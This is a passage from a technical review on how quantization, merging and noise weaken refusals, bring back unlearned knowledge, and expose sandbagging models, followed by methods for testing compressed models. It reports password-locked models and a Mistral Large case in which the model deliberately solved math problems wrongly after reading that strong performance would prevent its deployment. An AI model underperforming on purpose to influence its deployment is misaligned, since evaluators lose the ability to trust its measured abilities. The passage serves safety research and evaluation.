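The two task vectors were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.011, so they did not cancel each other. But the refusal vector was four to five times as long as the grading vector in each layer, partly because the refusal training set had about 262,000 examples and the grading set had 9,000. TIES keeps only the largest changes and, where two task vectors have changes with opposite signs, uses the sign of the larger one. The refusal vector had the larger change in 73.5% of these conflicts.

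Plain averaging halves both vectors whatever their size, so length alone can't explain its result. Halving evidently left enough of the refusal vector to produce refusals, but not enough of the grading vector to produce grades. When Choudhary and colleagues reduced the refusal training to 9,000 examples, plain averaging still gave only 10.5% correct grades. DARE-TIES, which discards changes at random before merging, now gave 20.0%, but its refusal rate fell to 29.2%.

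The researchers describe this as refusal overwriting recognition of harm, but the failure may be narrower. Guessing among four grades would be right about a quarter of the time, so a score near zero means that the model usually gave no valid grade, perhaps because it refused to answer. It might still have represented the harm internally, as other models do after losing the behavior that depends on that representation. A probe on the merged models could test this.

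Although its training was about safety, the model trained to grade harm saw its refusal rate fall from 28.7% to 0.8% because it had learned to answer harmful prompts with a number. A grade is not a harmful answer, but grading had replaced the model's habit of refusing.

### Lost suppressors, forgetting and dilution

None of these experiments measured whether the harmful answer's raw score rose, so none shows directly that a student or a merged model lost a suppressor. Forgetting is the better explanation for the students trained on harmless chats, because ordinary fine-tuning did similar damage and the refusal direction still worked when it was active. Forgetting doesn't explain a student that starts from a base model and never sees a refusal, because that student never learned to refuse. The multilingual students seem to have learned a different way of responding to harmful prompts, since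 changing the training answers was enough to make two of them safer.

Dilution explains much of the difference between merges. Averaging with a pretrained model scales down everything that safety training added, while merging skills into a chat model leaves it in place. Refusal survived much better in the second case. The sudden fall in Gemma's toxicity score is the main result that dilution doesn't easily explain. If researchers repeated that sweep with harmful requests and tracked the raw scores of both the refusal and the harmful answer, they could see whether a suppressor fails first or the refusal score gradually drops below that of the harmful answer.

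## Unlearned knowledge and hidden abilities that return

Nobody knows in advance exactly what a model could say if it stopped refusing. Researchers can avoid this problem by suppressing knowledge or abilities they know a model has, then measuring how much returns when they damage the weights. In machine unlearning, they train the model to lose specific knowledge. In tests of sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance, they make it do badly at a task it can do well.

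### How unlearning works

An unlearning method starts with a forget set, the text whose influence should disappear, and usually a retain set of text that the model should still know. Training then minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much weight the retain set gets. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested two versions of the forget term. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, so that each step makes the forget text less likely. Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the forget text as the rejected answer in a variant of DPO, which also keeps the model closer to its starting point. They used each version alone and with two kinds of retain term, either ordinary training on the retain set or a penalty for changing the model's predictions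 on it.

Their main benchmark, MUSE, includes a reference model to compare unlearned models against. Its makers started with a model whose pretraining data did not include the Harry Potter novels. They fine-tuned one copy on the novels and a fan encyclopedia about them, and another copy on the encyclopedia alone. Unlearning starts from the first copy, and perfect unlearning would produce something like the second.

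### What 4-bit rounding brought back

The table shows scores out of 100 before and after simple 4-bit rounding. For verbatim recall, the model sees the start of a passage from the novels, and the score measures how closely its continuation matches the real text.

| Model | Verbatim recall of novels | Questions about novels | Questions about encyclopedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 → 85.3 | 59.4 → 36.8 | 66.9 → 50.5 |
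| Never trained on the novels | 14.3 → 13.6 | 28.9 → 24.1 | 74.5 → 62.0 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent, retain training | 0.0 → 17.9 | 2.9 → 33.7 | 44.2 → 51.9 |
| Gradient ascent, retain penalty | 13.0 → 75.6 | 15.1 → 34.6 | 33.7 → 51.3 |
| NPO alone | 0.0 → 7.0 | 0.0 → 5.3 | 0.0 → 17.8 |
| NPO, retain training | 0.4 → 66.0 | 13.4 → 31.9 | 58.6 → 53.2 |
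| NPO, retain penalty | 12.4 → 70.9 | 13.7 → 34.2 | 35.1 → 50.4 |

Zhang and colleagues report that models trained with a retain term kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge before 4-bit quantization and 83% after. Rounding to 8 bits changed little. On a second dataset of BBC news articles, GPTQ and AWQ restored about as much knowledge as simple rounding did, probably because their calibration text was too general to preserve the unlearning.

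The percentages after quantization seem to use a generous baseline. For gradient ascent with a retain penalty, the researchers report 89%, which is 75.6 divided by the quantized original's 85.3. Dividing by the unquantized original's 99.8 gives 76%. The recovery is large with either baseline and is clearest in verbatim recall. The questions are a weaker measure because a model can answer some of them from the encyclopedia, and the model that never saw the novels still scored 28.9.

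The last column suggests that quantization reversed most of the unlearning update, including the accidental damage, rather than removing only a suppressor. Gradient ascent with a retain penalty had halved the encyclopedia score, and quantization raised it again to 51.3, close to the quantized original's 50.5. Gradient ascent alone still gave zeros after quantization only because it had ruined the model.

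This fits the earlier explanation that rounding erases small weight changes. *QUAIL* (2026) found that under standard unlearning methods, more than 99.9% of weights rounded to the same 4-bit value as before. For a neuron with 4,096 inputs, that leaves at most about four changed weights, too few for even a consistent change to stand out clearly from the rounding noise.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the recovery to the small learning rates used in unlearning and to the retain term, both of which keep the weights close to where they started. The learning rate can't be the whole explanation, because fine-tuning the model on the novels used the same rate, 0.00001, and the same number of passes through the data, yet most of what the model learned survived 4-bit rounding. The retain term is a better candidate, since much less knowledge came back after NPO alone than after NPO with either retain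 term.

### Where the effect fails to appear

*Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) reproduced the failure in Llama-2-7B, again mainly at 4 bits. But the failure does not happen with every method or kind of knowledge.

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, quantized models unlearned with NPO and with RMU, a method that pushes the model's internal activity on the forget text towards a random direction. At 4 bits, the NPO model's score on questions about the Harry Potter novels rose from 2.1 to 30.3. On WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, where guessing would give 25%, the NPO model's accuracy stayed at 28% after quantization and the RMU model's went from 27% to 26%.

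The model had learned the novels in one benchmark through recent fine-tuning, and the hazardous knowledge in the other through ordinary training. The unlearning may also have been harsher on WMDP. General knowledge accuracy was 46% after NPO and 60% after RMU, and when Fan and colleagues posed one of the questions without answer options, the NPO model replied with a repeated fragment of text. A change that does this much damage is probably too large for quantization to round away. The tests of the quantized WMDP models were also all multiple-choice, so they would have missed any knowledge that returned only in free text.

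Two studies of RMU found opposite effects of 4-bit quantization. Zhang and colleagues found that it raised the model's score on questions about the novels from 0 to 29.3, while Fan and colleagues found that it lowered the score from 24.4 to 8.2. Before quantization, Zhang's model had lost all its knowledge of the encyclopedia and Fan's had kept most of it, so the two studies hardly tested the same intervention.

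Wider surveys also found no general return of knowledge. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) found no distinctive rise in text-overlap scores after quantization. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) tested 150 unlearned models, and these scores fell in many of them. *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025) repeated the quantization test on its own method, which changes internal activity more drastically than NPO. Rounding to 4 bits had a marginal effect in Llama-2-7B, had none in Gemma-7B, and made Qwen2-7B forget more. *KUDA* (2026), another method that shifts internal representations, also kept its effect at 4 bits, with some loss of ordinary ability.

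### Making the suppression sturdier

Larger updates should survive quantization better than small ones, so Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate tenfold but updated only the parts of the network with the most influence on the forget loss. For gradient ascent with a retain penalty, verbatim recall after quantization fell from 75.6 to 16.4, close to the score of the model that never saw the novels. The encyclopedia score also fell, from 51.3 to 35.5. With ordinary retain training instead of the penalty, the larger updates cut the unquantized model's truthfulness score from 35.1 to 0.2. The researchers call their method highly sensitive to its settings.

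Later repairs are designed to avoid this drawback. *QUAIL* trains the model until its raw scores have changed by a set margin, so that the change survives rounding. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) searches for weights that can shift slightly in any direction, including through rounding, without undoing the forgetting. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that verbatim recall of the novels was 0.9 both before and after 4-bit rounding. Recall of the news articles rose from 1.1 to 5.8, well below the 20.1 of a quantized model that had never trained on them.

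Unlearning that survives quantization is sturdy, but the model can still contain the knowledge. When Fan and colleagues fine-tuned their unlearned models on the forget text, hazardous knowledge returned, although some methods resisted much better than others. *RepSelect* (2026) found that quantization raised the probability of correct answers by at most 0.1 points with its own method, and that fine-tuning on related text was at least as strong as any other attack against every method it compared.

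### Same outputs, different knowledge

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, separated suppression from removal more cleanly. They trained one 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean text, and another on the English text alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically and the bilingual model appeared, from its outputs, to have forgotten Korean.

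The researchers then fine-tuned both models on Korean. The bilingual model learned it much faster than the twin. A third model, trained from random weights to copy the same outputs, was about as slow as the twin. The pattern was the same in a second set of models, which were meant to keep addition and subtraction and forget multiplication and division.

Fast relearning alone would be weak evidence of suppression, but the twin provides a baseline for how long it takes to learn Korean from scratch. The bilingual model relearned Korean faster than the twin learned it, so its weights must still have held something that helped.

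A student trained from random weights doesn't inherit the hidden ability because it starts with no Korean and trains only on outputs that show almost none. Nothing in that training would make it learn the ability and also learn to suppress it. Starting from random weights may be essential, because when König and colleagues trained students from the same model families as their teachers, some picked up weakened refusal from harmless answers.

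In practice nobody has a perfect model to copy, so Lee and colleagues used three standard methods to make models unlearn Korean, or multiplication and division, and distilled each result into a model with random weights. The students resisted relearning much better than their teachers, and some came close to a model trained on filtered data. The teacher's quality mattered. On arithmetic, the weakest results came from RMU, whose teacher scored 62% on the skills to keep and 6.8% on those to forget. The teacher from the best method scored 80% and 1.3%.

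### The cost of a fresh start

Distilling into random weights means training a whole new model. To save some of that computation, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO, which damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation. The damaged weights are

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ scales it, and $\alpha$ now sets the amount of damage. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a weight of 0.5 and a noise value of 0.2 give 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.06 × 0.2 = 0.212, so most of the damage comes from shrinking the weights. The unlearned model then serves as the teacher. Its outputs repair the abilities it displays and leave the hidden ones broken.

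Damaging the model more made it more resistant to relearning, but it then needed more repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% of the computation. This is still far more computation than ordinary unlearning, which takes a short round of fine-tuning. UNDO needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

UNDO worked less well on a real model, Gemma-2-2B. It slowed the relearning of hazardous knowledge but lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 4.88%, a trade-off similar to that of other methods. The researchers suspect they did too little repair, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much data as the model was originally trained on.

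Developers who prune a model and then retrain it on the original model's answers already follow the same sequence of damage and selective repair. The abilities that return depend on the answers used for retraining. When Dhoka and colleagues retrained a pruned Qwen model without safety examples, it still refused only half of unsafe prompts. If the original model had first unlearned the dangerous material, the same process might not restore that material.

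### Noise that raises a score

Researchers can also know what ability is hidden in a second case, sandbagging, which they often study with password-locked models. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. The hidden ability is known because the model shows its full ability when given the password. A few good demonstrations were often enough to restore that ability without the password.

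Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, tried to expose sandbagging without demonstrations by adding random noise to the weights. Noise should make an honest model perform worse, but it may improve a sandbagging model's performance by breaking the suppressor before the ability.

Suppose a model can answer 80% of questions correctly, but a suppressor holds it to 20%. The figures below are invented.

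| Noise | Accuracy with no suppressor | Questions on which the suppressor still works | Accuracy of the sandbagging model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 100% | 20% |
| Low | 78% | 50% | 49% |
| Medium | 60% | 10% | 56% |
| High | 25% | 0% | 25% |

At medium noise, the sandbagging model has 60% accuracy on nine-tenths of the questions and 20% on the rest, which averages to 56%. Tice and colleagues divide the best accuracy at any noise level by the accuracy without noise. This improvement ratio is 56/20 = 2.8 for the sandbagging model and 1 for the honest one.

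The test works only if the suppressor is more fragile than the ability. If the suppressor kept working on every question until the noise was high, accuracy would stay at 20% and then rise to 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four options. The ratio would be 1.25 even though no hidden ability had returned.

Tice and colleagues tried about 100 noise levels with five random draws of noise. When models were instructed to underperform, the ratio was between 1.18 and 10.3, compared with 1.00 to 1.14 for the same models with ordinary instructions. A simple classifier using only this ratio identified sandbagging with 96.2% accuracy on models it had not been trained on.

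Guessing could account for part of this improvement. The ratio of 10.3 came from a multiple-choice science test, and it implies that the model scored below 10% before the noise was added. Random guessing alone would raise that score by a factor of about 2.6. Results on written math problems are more convincing because guessing rarely helps there. Those ratios were about 1.8 for two models instructed to underperform and 5.0 for a password-locked DeepSeek model.

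In the most realistic test, Mistral Large received no instruction to fail, but while looking through files it found a note that it would not be deployed if it did too well at math. It then solved 66.6% of 30 problems, and in its written reasoning it often cited the note as a reason to answer wrongly. Two versions of the model with added noise solved all 30 without mentioning the note. The noise may have only made the model worse at connecting the note with the task, which could happen without a dedicated suppressor in the weights.

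### A harder test of the noise method

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, one team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and another team tried to identify the sandbaggers. Both sandbaggers were versions of Llama-3.3-70B that imitated a real, weaker model with 8 billion parameters. The auditors classified only one of the five models correctly at first, and two after they were allowed to train the models.

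The researchers tried noise after the game, when they already knew which models were sandbagging. The average ratio was 1.094 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where it was not. The difference was statistically significant but smaller than the spread within either group. Noise also sometimes improved the sandbagging models after the password had unlocked them. The method therefore couldn't distinguish deliberate underperformance from the unintentional kind.

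The ratio also depends on how much ability a model hides. A model that scores 50% but could score 60% can reach a ratio of at most 1.2 by revealing its full ability. The game's rules required a gap of only 10 percentage points, so weak signals don't necessarily mean that these suppressors were hard to break.

Fine-tuning worked better, and one correct demonstration of a task was enough to restore both sandbaggers' full performance on it. But the training also taught them new abilities. One gained 35 points on a set of hacking challenges, whereas its password raised its score by only 13. Honest models sometimes gained about 10 points on ordinary benchmarks, which made them look as if they had been sandbagging.

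*Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets* describes another failure. It used noise to generate varied answers, trained the model on a tenth of them, then tested it without noise. Adding the noise was "surprisingly ineffective".

### From planted suppressors to refusal

Among these experiments, the closest match to refusal comes from Zhang and colleagues, who trained a model to reply that it did not know the answer to questions about certain famous people. Its score on direct questions fell from 76.4 to 25.7, but its score on filling in missing words about the same people fell only from 85.9 to 76.6. After 4-bit rounding, the score on direct questions rose to 47.3, while the fill-in score fell to 66.6. The model's tendency to say it did not know had weakened even though its knowledge had also declined slightly, which is what one would expect from a fragile suppressor.

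Ordinary refusal seems to withstand rounding better than unlearning does. Kadadekar's 4-bit GGUF models refused almost as often as the originals, by the judge's count. If rounding reversed safety training as thoroughly as it reverses unlearning, they would have stopped refusing almost entirely.

Kaya's random errors come close to a noise test for refusal, and on average they did not make models more compliant. These averages can't be compared directly with improvement ratios, which use only the best result. The most damaging of the six errors in Llama-3.2-3B raised harmful compliance from 45.0% to 51.5%, a ratio of 1.14, which is no more than Tice and colleagues saw in honest models.

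Much of the difference probably comes from how researchers installed the suppressors. Unlearning and password-locking are short, narrow rounds of training, like the fine-tuning that produced a wrapper of a few neurons in small models. Safety training usually covers many kinds of request over several stages, and preference methods can spread its effects across the network. A safeguard added late through a brief fine-tune on one dangerous subject would be closer to unlearning, and rounding the weights could remove it just as easily.

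A model can also have several suppressors that work independently. Taylor and colleagues trained their sandbagging models to stop refusing harmful requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, but the hidden abilities did not return, and performance on most tasks got worse.

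## How to test a compressed model

To find out how compression changed a model's refusals, a tester has to compare the compressed model with the original while keeping everything else the same, which is difficult.

### The exact file and its baseline

The test should use the exact file that people will run, because a result for one 4-bit version may not apply to another. For example, one of the two AWQ versions of Llama-3.2-3B lost many refusals, while the other lost almost none. A useful report identifies the file, its source and the program that ran it.

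The baseline is the original model, run with the same prompts, chat template, system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) and decoding settings, which control how the program picks each token. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, makes the two models easiest to compare. Most people run models with some randomness, so a thorough test also collects several randomly sampled responses per prompt.

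Even the same model can give different answers in two runs. Different programs add the same numbers in different orders, and the tiny rounding differences can change a close decision. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* measured this on two Cloudflare models that choose from fixed lists of options. The table shows the percentage of 2,400 decisions that changed.

| What changed | 9B model | 27B model |
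|---|---|---|
| Nothing except a restart | 0–0.83% | 0–0.92% |
| Program running the original weights | 0.25–0.33% | 0.54–0.67% |
| Number of requests processed together | 0.33% | 0.62% |
| Low-level code for some layers | 0.42% | 0.58% |
| Quantization to 8 bits | 0.88–2.12% | 1.04–1.62% |
| Quantization to 4 bits | 5.79% | 3.50–5.67% |

The effect of 4-bit quantization was clearly larger than all the noise, but the effect of 8-bit quantization sometimes was not. One 8-bit version of the smaller model changed 21 decisions, while restarting a 4-bit version of the same model changed 20.

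Free-text answers can vary more, because one changed token affects everything after it. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues reran each of their original models four times with the prompts in a different order. Between two runs of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 36 of 472 responses changed label, 17 in one direction and 19 in the other. Across seven models, reruns changed the harmful compliance rate by up to 2.75 points. A tester should therefore run the baseline at least twice, and treat a compressed model's difference from the baseline as noise if it is no larger than the difference between those runs. *Exact on Paper* (2026) also separates noise caused by restarting a server from noise caused by reordering its requests.

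### Four measurements together

A full test measures harmful compliance, over-refusal, capability and coherence, because any one of them can mislead on its own. When Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues ran Qwen1.5-MoE with fewer experts, it became much more willing to answer harmful requests that came with instructions not to refuse. It also refused fewer harmless prompts, 18.8% instead of 24.0%, which would look like an improvement in a test that measured only over-refusal.

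Teams should run safety tests even on models that pass a quality check. Kadadekar, whose hidden-danger models would have passed one, recommends running both kinds of test on every model. The time and computing power needed are a weak reason to skip either test, since Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues could generate and judge answers to 1,416 requests in minutes on a single graphics card.

The harmful requests should range from blatant to borderline, because a compressed model may still refuse blatant requests even when its margin for refusing has shrunk. They should also cover every language the model's users are likely to write in. Qwen2.5-7B lost refusals in Korean and Arabic after 4-bit quantization but almost none in English. People who read each language should check the labels that model judges assign, because *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*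 (2026) found substantial disagreement between judges in all the languages it compared.

### The Qwen3 audit

A November 2026 audit by Agnihotri and colleagues shows why the test needs free-text answers. They compared Qwen3-4B with an 8-bit version and two 4-bit versions, one made by simple rounding and the other with AWQ. The table shows percentages. Higher is better except in the last two rows, where lower is better.

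| Test | Format | Original | 8-bit | AWQ | Simple 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert science questions | Multiple choice | 37.3 | 39.7 | 38.7 | 35.7 |
| General knowledge | Multiple choice | 71.6 | 71.9 | 70.5 | 67.3 |
| School science | Multiple choice | 49.7 | 49.0 | 45.7 | 44.7 |
| Avoiding social bias | Multiple choice | 42.0 | 43.7 | 44.0 | 39.0 |
| Truthfulness | Multiple choice | 51.5 | 50.8 | 50.3 | 51.9 |
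| Ethical judgment | Multiple choice | 68.2 | 70.0 | 65.0 | 62.9 |
| Following instructions | Free text | 83.3 | 80.3 | 77.7 | 82.3 |
| Ordinary user requests | Free text | 66.0 | 62.7 | 62.3 | 57.7 |
| Deception | Free text | 42.7 | 47.0 | 45.3 | 53.7 |
| Harmful compliance | Free text | 14.7 | 13.3 | 11.0 | 19.0 |

On the multiple-choice tests, simple 4-bit rounding lowered the scores for bias and ethics by 3.0 and 5.4 points, about as much as the scores for general knowledge and school science. In free text, however, the same model's deception rate rose by 11 points and its harmful compliance rose by 4.3. A multiple-choice test compares the probabilities of prewritten answers, so the model never has to choose between answering and refusing.

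The audit doesn't show that safety broke first. Success on ordinary user requests fell by 8.3 points, twice the rise in harmful compliance, and the AWQ version complied with fewer harmful requests than the original. Agnihotri and colleagues also ran each test only once, on 300 prompts, and calculated no confidence intervals.

Their results for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B show why coherence belongs in the test. Simple 4-bit rounding raised its harmful compliance from 56.7% to 77.6%, an increase of 21 points, but 42% of its responses were incoherent. The coherence check looked for repetition. It split each response into overlapping sequences of three words or word pieces and calculated

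$$R = \frac{N_{\text{total}} - N_{\text{unique}}}{N_{\text{total}}}.$$

A response with 100 such sequences, 60 of them distinct, has an $R$ of 0.4. The researchers counted any response with an $R$ above 0.3 as incoherent, which catches loops but misses fluent nonsense.

Most of the apparent rise in compliance disappears when incoherent responses are excluded. Of the 450 responses, the judge labeled 349 compliant and the repetition check flagged 189 as incoherent. These add up to 538, so at least 88 responses were both. Between 160 and 261 responses, or 36% to 58%, were therefore coherent and compliant. The same calculation for the original model gives 54% to 57%, so coherent compliance rose by at most about 4 percentage points and may have fallen sharply.

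This collapse was hard to see in the multiple-choice scores. None fell by more than 5.1 points, while the share of coding tasks the model solved dropped from 41.5% to 9.2%.

### Phrase matching, judges and human readers

Phrase matching can also miss refusals when only the model's wording has changed. In *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-3B on 200 harmful requests, each placed after a long stretch of harmless filler text. They deleted about 70% of the key–value cache before the model answered. The measured refusal rate fell from 98.0% to 80.5% with phrase matching but was nearly unchanged with a trained classifier (99.0% to 99.5%).

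A human reader agreed with the classifier in 53 of the 56 disputed cases. Most of these responses were soft refusals, which decline to help without using a stock phrase. The two methods differed even more on a 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B, where the phrase-matching refusal rate fell from 96% to 39% while the classifier's stayed at 100%. But on a different set of harmful requests, the classifier's rate for Qwen also fell, from 97.0% to 92.5%, so a drop in stock phrases sometimes does reflect a drop in refusals.

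Compression makes this error more likely, because models that lose refusals also tend to vary their wording. In Kadadekar's tests, the largest gap between the two methods was 65 points, for a 4-bit GGUF version of Mistral-7B. A tester who can use only phrase matching should at least read the responses it counts as compliance.

Model judges are better, but they agree more about refusal than about harm. Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Suppose two judges each call 6 of 100 answers harmful but have only 2 of those in common. They still agree on 92 answers, because both call 90 harmless. Judges labeling at random at the same rates would agree on about 89, so kappa is

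$$\frac{0.920 - 0.887}{1 - 0.887} \approx 0.29.$$

In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), two judges agreed closely on whether a response was a refusal, with a kappa of about 0.95 for both models. They agreed much less on whether it was unsafe compliance, with a kappa of 0.47 for one model and 0.21 for the other. Switching judges changed the overall rate of unsafe compliance from 6.4% to 17.4%, but had much less effect on a difference between two experimental conditions, which went from 11.5 to 9.9 points.

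A change measured with one judge is therefore more reliable than either of the rates used to calculate it, but it can still vary with the judge. Qwen3-4B's compliance rose by 4.3 points under one judge and 8.2 under another, though the two tests also used different prompts. The judge may also make more mistakes on the compressed model than on the original. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges become less reliable on distorted text and on models other than the ones used to validate them. Both conditions can apply to a badly compressed model.

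For these reasons, people should read some of the responses without knowing which model wrote them, especially the responses to prompts where the label changed. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues had two annotators read 587 responses. These included all the responses to such prompts from the original and compressed versions of two models. The annotators agreed on 97.3%. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the judge had found that compliance rose by 6.6 points. The annotators found a rise of 4.7 points when they counted partial help as compliance. When they counted only clearly harmful answers, the rise was 2.5 points and not statistically significant.

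Raters should record separately whether each response helps, refuses and makes sense, as in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026). In that paper, both raters found that 4 of 67 responses the judge had flagged as harmful were incoherent. Raters should also check a random sample of responses whose labels did not change. If they find no errors in 100 of these, the true error rate is probably below 3%.

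### Counting flips

Because both models answer the same prompts, a tester can compare them one prompt at a time. A flip is a prompt on which one model refuses and the other complies. Suppose a test of 300 harmful requests gives these results:

| | Compressed model refuses | Compressed model complies |
|---|---|---|
| Original refuses | 231 | 24 |
| Original complies | 6 | 39 |

The compressed model answers 24 requests that the original refused and refuses 6 that the original answered. The net loss is 18 refusals, or 6 per 100 requests, which raises harmful compliance from 15% to 21%. Counting only the 24 lost refusals would overstate the net loss as 8 per 100.

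McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain this. It ignores the 270 prompts on which the models agree, because they contain no information about the direction of change. If compression had no overall effect, each of the 30 flips would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 24 to 6 is

$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{6}\binom{30}{k}\frac{1}{2^{30}} \approx 0.001.$$

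An ordinary comparison of 15% with 21%, which treats the two sets of answers as unrelated samples, gives a $p$ of about 0.06 and could lead the tester to dismiss the change. The size of the change has its own uncertainty. With $b$ flips in one direction, $c$ in the other and $n$ prompts, an approximate 95% interval is

$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}},$$

which here runs from 2.5 to 9.5 points. Reports should give both flip counts, since *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) points out that any reader can then recompute the test. *RefusalBench* (2026) uses the same method to compare refusals by successive versions of Anthropic's Opus models.

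The Qwen3 audit gives only rates, not the number of labels that changed, but the strength of its evidence can still be estimated. Harmful compliance in the simple 4-bit version of Qwen3-4B rose from 44 prompts to 57, a net change that is significant at the usual 5% level only if at most 37 of the 300 labels changed. In Kaya's experiments, 8-bit rounding alone changed 9.6% of judgments in a model of similar size, which would be 29 out of 300, and 4-bit rounding could easily change more than 37. Deception rose by a net 33 prompts, which would be significant even if around 200 labels had changed. The audit therefore provides good evidence that deception increased, but it is uncertain whether harmful compliance did.

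A small test set can even make a compressed model look safer than the original when it is less safe. Agnihotri and colleagues also tested the 4-bit model on a separate set of 24 harmful requests, and a judge found that it complied with 7, while the original complied with 8.

A nonsignificant result doesn't show that a model is safe, because the test may have been too small. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues call two models equivalent only if the 90% interval for the change lies within 3 points of zero. If 30 of 300 labels flip, 15 each way, the interval extends about 3 points on each side of zero, so a test of 300 prompts can barely establish equivalence even when nothing has changed overall. With 900 prompts and the same rate of flips, it extends only about 1.7 points on each side.

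Someone who compares many files, languages and prompt styles also needs to correct for the number of tests, since about one in 20 will look significant by chance.

McNemar's test can miss real damage that goes in both directions. If a compressed model answers 20 more requests about weapons and refuses 20 more about fraud, the flips split evenly and $p$ is 1. *Instability Floors* (2026) found in simulations that a test of this kind has almost no power to detect effects whose direction alternates between cases. Testers should break the flips down by subject and compare the total with the number of flips between two runs of the baseline.

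### Safety loss against capability loss

A tester who claims that refusal breaks before capability has to measure both in the same way. Comparing a refusal rate with an accuracy score is unfair because accuracy hides much of what compression does. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared six quantization methods on seven tests. Accuracy changed by 2 points at most, but up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, a 4-bit version of the larger Cloudflare model got only six fewer questions right than the original out of 31,275, but it got 436 wrong that the original got right and 430 right that the original got wrong.

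A compressed model gains almost as many right answers as it loses because models usually choose their wrong answers by a smaller margin, so compression changes those answers more often. When Dutta and colleagues quantized Llama-2-7B-Chat with AWQ, the model changed 8.5% of its right answers on a knowledge test and 14.9% of its wrong ones. With four options, a changed wrong answer has at least about a one-in-three chance of becoming right.

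Suppose the compressed model in the earlier example also answers 300 knowledge questions, of which the original got 200 right. It gets 20 of those wrong but gains 18 others. Its accuracy falls by only 0.7 points, while its refusal rate falls by 6, so refusal seems about nine times as fragile. The shares of the original behavior that it lost tell a different story:

| | Lost | Gained | Net change | Share of original lost |
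|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals of harmful requests | 24 of 255 | 6 of 45 | −6.0 points | 9.4% |
| Correct answers | 20 of 200 | 18 of 100 | −0.7 points | 10.0% |

By this measure, compression disturbed refusals slightly less than it disturbed correct answers. The net loss of refusals still matters for deployment, but it is weak evidence that the safeguard is especially fragile. The loss arises mostly because the original model refused nearly every request, so compression could remove many refusals but add only a few.

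The two tests should also be equally difficult. Dutta and colleagues found that one 4-bit method flipped 8% to 16% of answers on a hard knowledge test and 3% to 6% on an easier test of physical common sense. Blatantly harmful requests are easy to refuse, so a fair comparison would pair them with easy questions, ideally ones the original model answers by a similar margin. The average difference between two models' predictions can't replace a count of flips. According to *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026), the theoretical maximum number of flips for a given difference is several times the number that compression actually causes.

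Guessing can also distort the comparison, so a tester should correct for it, as Dhoka and colleagues did with their pruned models. Without the correction, Llama-3.2-1B would seem to have kept 75% of its balanced refusal score instead of 39%.

Flips also don't measure how much harm a change does. Dutta and colleagues describe them as only a warning that the model behaves differently. If a compressed model starts answering a request about explosives that it used to refuse, a new refusal to write an insult does not make up for it.

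### Testing for a suppressor

Even a large, well-measured loss of refusals doesn't show that compression removed a suppressive component. The possible explanations make different predictions about the raw scores and about the answers:

| Explanation | Harmful answer's raw score | Refusal's raw score | Competent harmful answers | Ordinary ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressor lost | Rises | Stays the same | Increase | Stays the same |
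| Competing refusal weakened | Stays the same | Falls | Increase | Stays the same |
| General damage | Usually falls | Usually falls | May increase, then decrease | Falls |

The test starts with signed importance scores. To separate suppression from competition, the tester should calculate them from the harmful answer's own logit instead of its probability. If $z_B$ is that logit minus the average logit, then

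$$z_B(\text{without } w) \approx z_B - w\,\frac{\partial z_B}{\partial w}.$$

A weight $w$ should be suppressing the answer if $w \cdot \partial z_B/\partial w$ is negative. (The sign is the reverse of the earlier score, which used a loss.) For an answer of several tokens, the tester can supply the text one token at a time and add up the results. The tester should use different prompts to find the weights and to test them.

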